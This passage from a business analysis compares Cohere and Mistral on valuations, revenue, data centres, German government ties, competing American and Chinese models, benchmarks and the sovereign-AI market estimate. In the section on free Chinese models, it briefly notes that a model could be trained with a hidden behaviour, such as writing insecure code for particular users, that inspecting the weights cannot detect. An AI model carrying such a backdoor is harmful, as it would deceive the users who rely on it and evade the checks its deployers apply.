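|---|---|---|
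| Valuation after the latest round | $25.4 billion, if the round reaches its target | About $24 billion |
| Annual recurring revenue | $265 million to $400 million in September 2026 (estimate, Cohere alone) | On track for $1 billion at the end of 2026 |
| Customers | 300 | More than 125 |
| Staff | More than 1,000, by Cohere's count | Not given in the September announcement |
| Computing capacity | Rented from CoreWeave and others, with C$1.7 billion promised for more in Canada by 2030 | 44 megawatts, with a target of 200 by the end of 2027 |
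| Licences for the weights | Apache 2.0 for Command A+ and Kolibri, non-commercial for many others | Open weights, on terms that differ by model |
| Examples of public customers | Canada's innovation department, Germany's Federal Employment Agency | Caisse des Dépôts, European Space Agency |

Investors value the two companies almost equally, although Mistral has far more revenue. Mistral's valuation is about 24 times the recurring revenue it expects at the end of 2026, while Cohere's is between 64 and 96 times the September estimates. Even if Cohere's revenue grew by half in the last three months of the year, its multiple would be at least 42. Mistral's revenue figure may include some income from renting out computing power, which usually earns a lower margin than software. But the gap between the multiples is so large that Cohere's valuation must depend more than Mistral's on future growth,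 or on investors with other reasons to support the company.

Cohere mostly rents its computing power, while Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wants Mistral to rely entirely on capacity it builds itself. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Mistral is spending €4 billion on data centres, with one running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden.

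In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to pay for 13,800 Nvidia processors (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). That is about 18 times as many as Aleph Alpha used to train Kolibri. The loan comes to about $60,000 per processor, which probably includes servers and networking. At that price, the C$1.7 billion Cohere promised to spend in Canada would buy about 20,000 processors, or fewer if it must also cover buildings and power. The new processors bring Mistral's capacity to the 44 megawatts in the table (European Business Magazine, *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres*).

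Mistral wants up to 1,000 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and is selling some of it before it is built. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes commitments of around five years, with no early exit, under which customers can use the computing power once Mistral has built it. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders, while the customers bear the risk of delays. The first five customers include Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution, and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, which is also a large investor in Mistral. As with Schwarz Group and Cohere, an order from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unrelated customer.

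Owning data centres gives Mistral more control than Cohere has, but also more fixed costs. If demand falls short, Mistral still has to repay its loans, whereas Cohere can rent less once its contracts run out.

Mistral is also exposed to American influence. Nvidia and Microsoft are investors, and Microsoft has agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing capacity. Microsoft is also integrating two Mistral models into its own products, according to StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). Under the EU's draft cloud act, a French company can aim for the two highest levels, which are currently closed to Cohere's subsidiary because its parent is Canadian. But auditors would have to check that none of Mistral's foreign investors or partners has decisive influence.

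In its September announcement, Mistral defined sovereignty as the customer's control over data, models, computing and the systems in use. This definition doesn't include the supplier's nationality, so it would suit Cohere equally well. When Mensch speaks to governments, he stresses ownership instead. In November 2025 he said that Europe "must own its AI future".

### The Franco-German agreement with Mistral and SAP

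Mensch said this when France and Germany announced that they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint press release published by the German digital ministry, lists four areas of work:

- a version of SAP's administrative software, which organisations use for budgets, purchasing and payroll, with built-in AI
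- automatic checking and sorting of invoices
- AI agents that help officials draft texts and help citizens fill in forms
- joint laboratories and staff training

A board chaired by ministers from both countries was to oversee the work. The four parties planned to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 that would settle the scope, governance and financing. Public authorities would then start using the first products between 2026 and 2030.

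In November 2025 the German government signed a letter of intent to explore closer cooperation, but it did not sign such an agreement. The Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) reported this on 3 December 2026, citing the government's answer to a parliamentary question.

In October, the newspaper Die Welt had reported that Germany had left the project, quoting a government spokesperson who said that Berlin had no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the project independently. A few days later, the digital ministry denied any withdrawal and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026). The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because a letter of intent does not oblige anyone to buy anything. Germany had no contract to leave, and talks can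 continue for years without orders.

The government did not explain why there was no contract. Die Welt pointed to the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which created another supplier of sovereign AI for German authorities. Other European media mentioned doubts about the quality of Mistral's models. Procurement law may also have been a factor, because competitors could have challenged a binding agreement made with two named companies without a tender.

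### What it means that Berlin backs both companies

Germany's support for Mistral and Cohere is mostly political. It has a letter of intent with Mistral and plans a one-euro stake in Cohere, but neither guarantees the company any orders. The digital ministry said in July 2026 that it hoped European models would establish themselves in the long term, according to *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026).

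Supporting two suppliers makes sense for a government that worries about dependence. If Cohere or Mistral raises its prices or is bought by an American company, authorities can switch to the other. This works only if they can change models without rebuilding the systems that use them, so the design of the government's AI platforms matters more than which supplier it prefers.

The disadvantage is that neither company gets steady income from an anchor customer, and each has less to spend on its next model because they share a small market. But German public orders have so far been too small to finance a frontier model for even one of them. So if the government has to choose between competition and scale, competition is the better choice for now.

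The German government's planned special rights in Cohere could make that competition less fair. The government would be a customer of both companies but would have a say in only one. Unlike Canada, it has no financial reason to favour Cohere, because its stake would be one euro. But ministers who have presented the company as a German-Canadian champion will not want it to lose a large German tender.

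SAP invested in Aleph Alpha, works with Cohere and Mistral, and has an agreement with OpenAI, rather than committing to one model maker. Its customers already keep their accounts and personnel records in its software, so it can offer them whichever model they prefer. SAP can replace one model with another, which limits how much any model maker can charge.

### American services with European safeguards

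American companies have responded to European concerns with services that remove some of the risks but keep their own technology.

OpenAI for Germany, OpenAI's service with SAP for public bodies, was due to start in 2026 on SAP's Delos Cloud. A German company would run the machines, so OpenAI's staff would not need access to the data. But OpenAI would still supply the models and Microsoft the cloud software, so an American order to stop supplying either one would affect the service.

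Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other cloud regions, and German companies with staff in the EU run it. Because Amazon owns these companies, the service still has a parent company outside the EU, in Seattle. A German subsidiary of Cohere has the same weakness, since its parent company is in Toronto.

**Microsoft** offers several arrangements, ranging from ordinary data centres, where European staff control remote access, to a version that customers install on their own premises. Its legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

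Google's service for running Gemini models on isolated machines at the customer's own site is much closer to Cohere's business. A tax office that used it would keep its data in the building, as it would with a Cohere model, and would probably get a more capable model. But it would not get a copy of the weights that it could keep using on its own terms. Cohere has an advantage here only if its contract is better, for example because the licence doesn't expire. Under a one-year licence like the one in the Canadian government's first published contract, a Canadian supplier and an American one differ little in the control they give the customer, until Canada or the United States has a disagreement with Germany.

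That risk became real in June 2026, when a White House order cut off foreign customers from two Anthropic models. This is the best sales argument Cohere and Mistral have. Bergqvist told Reuters that politics affects access to AI and that customers should protect their supply chain. But France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, has said that complete autonomy in digital services is not feasible at this stage, according to 环球时报. Officials in Brussels increasingly care more about whether Europeans use AI than about who made it, according to Politico's European edition.

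### Free models from China

Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, replaced OpenAI's models with those of the European developer Mistral in May 2026. In October it switched to the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026). Melious, a European company, runs these models for Ecosia.

*德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (杨, 2026) summarises a Politico interview in which Ecosia's chief executive, Christian Kroll, explained why the German search engine had switched to Chinese open-source AI models. Kroll said Mistral's models were a year behind their competitors and its servers were often overloaded. The switch halved Ecosia's costs and improved performance. He also doubted that Mistral was sovereign, since it depends on international investors. In his view, Europe missed the first phase of AI but can now use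 other people's open models instead of spending billions on its own.

This is the experience of one customer with modest security needs, and Mistral released a new model, Large 4, around the time of the interview. But Kroll's argument also applies to Cohere. If AI is sovereign when the customer controls it, a German company running Qwen on German servers has sovereign AI.

Some authorities still have good reasons to avoid these models, including political bias. A developer may also have trained a model to behave differently in certain situations, such as by writing insecure code for particular users, and inspecting the weights can't rule this out. Testing reduces the risk but can't remove it. That risk may be decisive for a defence ministry, but it usually won't be for a search engine or a company that wants to sort invoices.

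Hardware requirements can also favour Cohere. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. An office would need at least seven H100 processors to hold them, while Command A+ needs two. But Qwen also comes in small versions, and some free alternatives come from outside China. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, fits on a single H100. Mealha also mentions Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers publish their training data as well.

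Free models limit what Cohere can charge, because customers can compare its price with the cost of building and running their own system. Canada's innovation department pays about C$690 (€430) per employee per year for North. At that rate, an authority with 1,000 users would pay €430,000 a year, roughly the cost of four engineers, who would struggle to build and maintain a comparable system. A large administration can spread development costs over many more users. Baden-Württemberg spent €1.2 million on developing its text assistant F13 in 2025, or about €23 for each of its 51,500 administrative workstations. F13 does less than North, and this figure may leave out much of the cost of running it, but the difference still gives large customers a strong reason to build their own.

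Cohere's most promising customers are therefore small and medium-sized organisations that can't hire such a team, and organisations that need a supplier to take responsibility when something fails. Both groups pay for service more than for the model, so Cohere could do well with a model that is good enough and would have trouble earning back the cost of a much better one.

### How the models compare

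The leading American models are well ahead of anything from Cohere. Command A+, which scored just under 37 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, was about level with one of Anthropic's smaller models when it came out in May 2026. Cohere's later language models are specialised, so Command A+ is still the best basis for comparison.

Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in early October, did well on some tasks but overall was behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers such as Kimi, 环球时报 reports. It ranked eighth among open-weight models, according to 송 (2026) in *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*, so customers who wanted to run a model on their own servers had seven more capable options.

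A score from May and a ranking from October aren't enough to show whether Cohere or Mistral has the better model. Mistral's Large 4 is newer than Cohere's Command A+, so it would be surprising if Command A+ beat it. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri, also from October, uses far less computing power per answer and doesn't compete with the top-ranked models.

How much this matters depends on the task. When an official asks a question about a contract, the search system supplies the facts and the model puts them into words. Good models have been able to do this for some time, and a better one won't help if the search finds the wrong contract. Good models can also already summarize documents, translate routine letters and sort incoming mail. For such tasks, a German authority may gain more from a model that handles German efficiently on its own hardware than from one that scores higher on scientific questions.

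The gap is much more important for agents that work through many steps, because small differences in reliability add up. Suppose one model gets 98% of steps right and another 99.5%, and a single mistake ruins the result. For a task with 50 steps, the chances of success are

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% and 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

A user who tests both models on single questions would hardly notice the difference. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, which helps both models, but how many they catch also depends on the model's ability. The difference is awkward for Cohere because it presents North mainly as a platform for agents. North's support for other companies' models is therefore valuable, since a customer can use Command for confidential routine work and a stronger model where the rules allow it.

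A weaker model can be a direct disadvantage in software security. Attackers can use the best model they have access to, while an authority whose sovereignty rules allow only Canadian or European models has to defend itself with a less capable one.

### Gomez's case for building frontier models

Gomez has not given up on the frontier despite the gap. When Cohere announced its funding round in October, its three founders published a blog post titled "Who gets to build the frontier for AI". The headline of Dina's article on the round includes the phrase "frontier fatalism", the belief that companies outside a few American and Chinese centres have already lost. Gomez had argued in Paris in June that democracies could build frontier models by working together.

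Recent history partly supports him. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders despite limited access to the best American chips. Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's early models showed that careful training can make up for a smaller budget. Later developers can learn from published research and don't have to repeat every failed experiment. Cohere also has much more money than it did when it trained Command A.

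The amounts are still small next to those of its American rivals. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion when Mistral announced its round. Anthropic would raise about $9.7 billion by selling 1% of its shares at that price, more than three times what Cohere plans to spend on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. Companies that are behind benefit from published methods, but the leaders now publish less and use their own best models to speed up their research.

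Mistral's results are the strongest evidence against Gomez's position. Mistral has more revenue than Cohere, a similar valuation and thousands of its own processors, but its newest large model ranked only eighth among open-weight models. To do better, Cohere would have to spend its money considerably more effectively than Mistral has.

The example of the Chinese developers is less encouraging for Cohere's business than for its engineers, because matching them would mean selling a model about as good as one that customers can download for free. Cohere could charge more only if customers distrust the Chinese models or value its service. That may be enough to make Cohere profitable, even if it doesn't lead the field.

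Cohere can probably build models that are strong for their size but somewhat behind the best, which is enough for many of its customers. On its present budget, it is unlikely to match the leading American models for long. Gomez's broader claim that some company outside the United States and China could match them is more plausible, but doing so would take several times the money that Cohere and Mistral have raised.

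### Acquisitions and the alliance with PwC

Cohere's other 2026 deals add specialised products and people who can install them, which suggests that the company is not relying on model quality alone.

**Reliant AI**, founded in 2023, makes software that helps pharmaceutical companies search and analyse scientific and clinical data. Baker McKenzie, the law firm that advised Cohere on its purchase of Reliant, names GSK and Kyowa Kirin among the customers Cohere takes over. Cohere plans to build the technology into a product called North for Pharma. Reliant has offices in Montréal and Berlin, and two of its founders became vice presidents at Cohere, one in each city, so Cohere gained staff in Berlin independently of Aleph Alpha.

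Baker McKenzie, Cohere's adviser, writes that such products solve problems that general AI cannot. That is a strong claim, since general models can also read medical papers. A specialist's advantage is more likely to come from licensed data, checks designed for the industry and experience with its rules, which are harder for competitors to match than a test score. Drug companies also guard their research closely enough to pay for private deployment.

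**AISLE**, which Cohere finished buying in November, finds and repairs software flaws. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed twelve flaws that AISLE had reported. AISLE suits private deployment because a bank or ministry may not want to send its source code to an outside service. The value of the purchase will depend on which models AISLE can use. If the best results require American frontier models, customers with strict sovereignty rules will get a weaker version.

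The alliance with PwC, announced on 5 October, is meant to bring in customers. PwC provides the consultants, and Cohere provides the models and its North platform, starting in Canada. Stan notes that the companies named no client, contract value or timetable beyond the start in Canada. PwC is also a customer of Cohere, so it can show clients a system it uses itself.

The alliance appeals to Cohere because PwC has far more people to install private deployments than Cohere could hire. But consultants recommend what their clients ask for, and in 2024 PwC became the first company to resell OpenAI's service for businesses, so Cohere will be one option among several. The alliance gives Cohere a sales channel, but the partners have not yet named a paying client.

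### What the $600 billion estimate counts

The consultancy McKinsey estimates that the sovereign AI market could be worth up to $600 billion by 2030. The figure covers the 30% to 40% of AI spending that McKinsey estimates sovereignty requirements could influence, so it includes much more than spending on companies such as Cohere.

Suppose a German ministry spends €10 million on an AI system in its own data centre. It might pay €5 million for chips and servers, €2 million for the building and electricity, €2 million for consultants and €1 million for the model and software. All €10 million would count as sovereign AI spending because sovereignty requirements influenced the whole project. Cohere could compete for the €1 million spent on the model and software, and perhaps for some of the consulting. The largest share would probably go to Nvidia and the companies that build its servers.

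American suppliers can also earn money from this demand. If a hospital chooses Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud because its data has to stay in the EU, a sovereignty requirement has influenced that spending. A hospital that downloads Qwen for the same reason spends money on hardware and staff but nothing on the model. The estimate therefore can't be used to predict how much customers will pay suppliers outside the United States and China.

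The word "could" also matters because a requirement may lead a customer to ask for a different contract without changing its supplier, and strict rules can reduce spending if they make a project too expensive. McKinsey advises governments and companies on AI strategy, so it benefits if they take the subject seriously, though this alone doesn't make the number wrong.

If Mistral reaches its target of $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and Cohere has $400 million, their combined revenue would equal about 0.2% of the $600 billion market as McKinsey defines it. Even if both grew tenfold by 2030, they would have only a few percent of that market.
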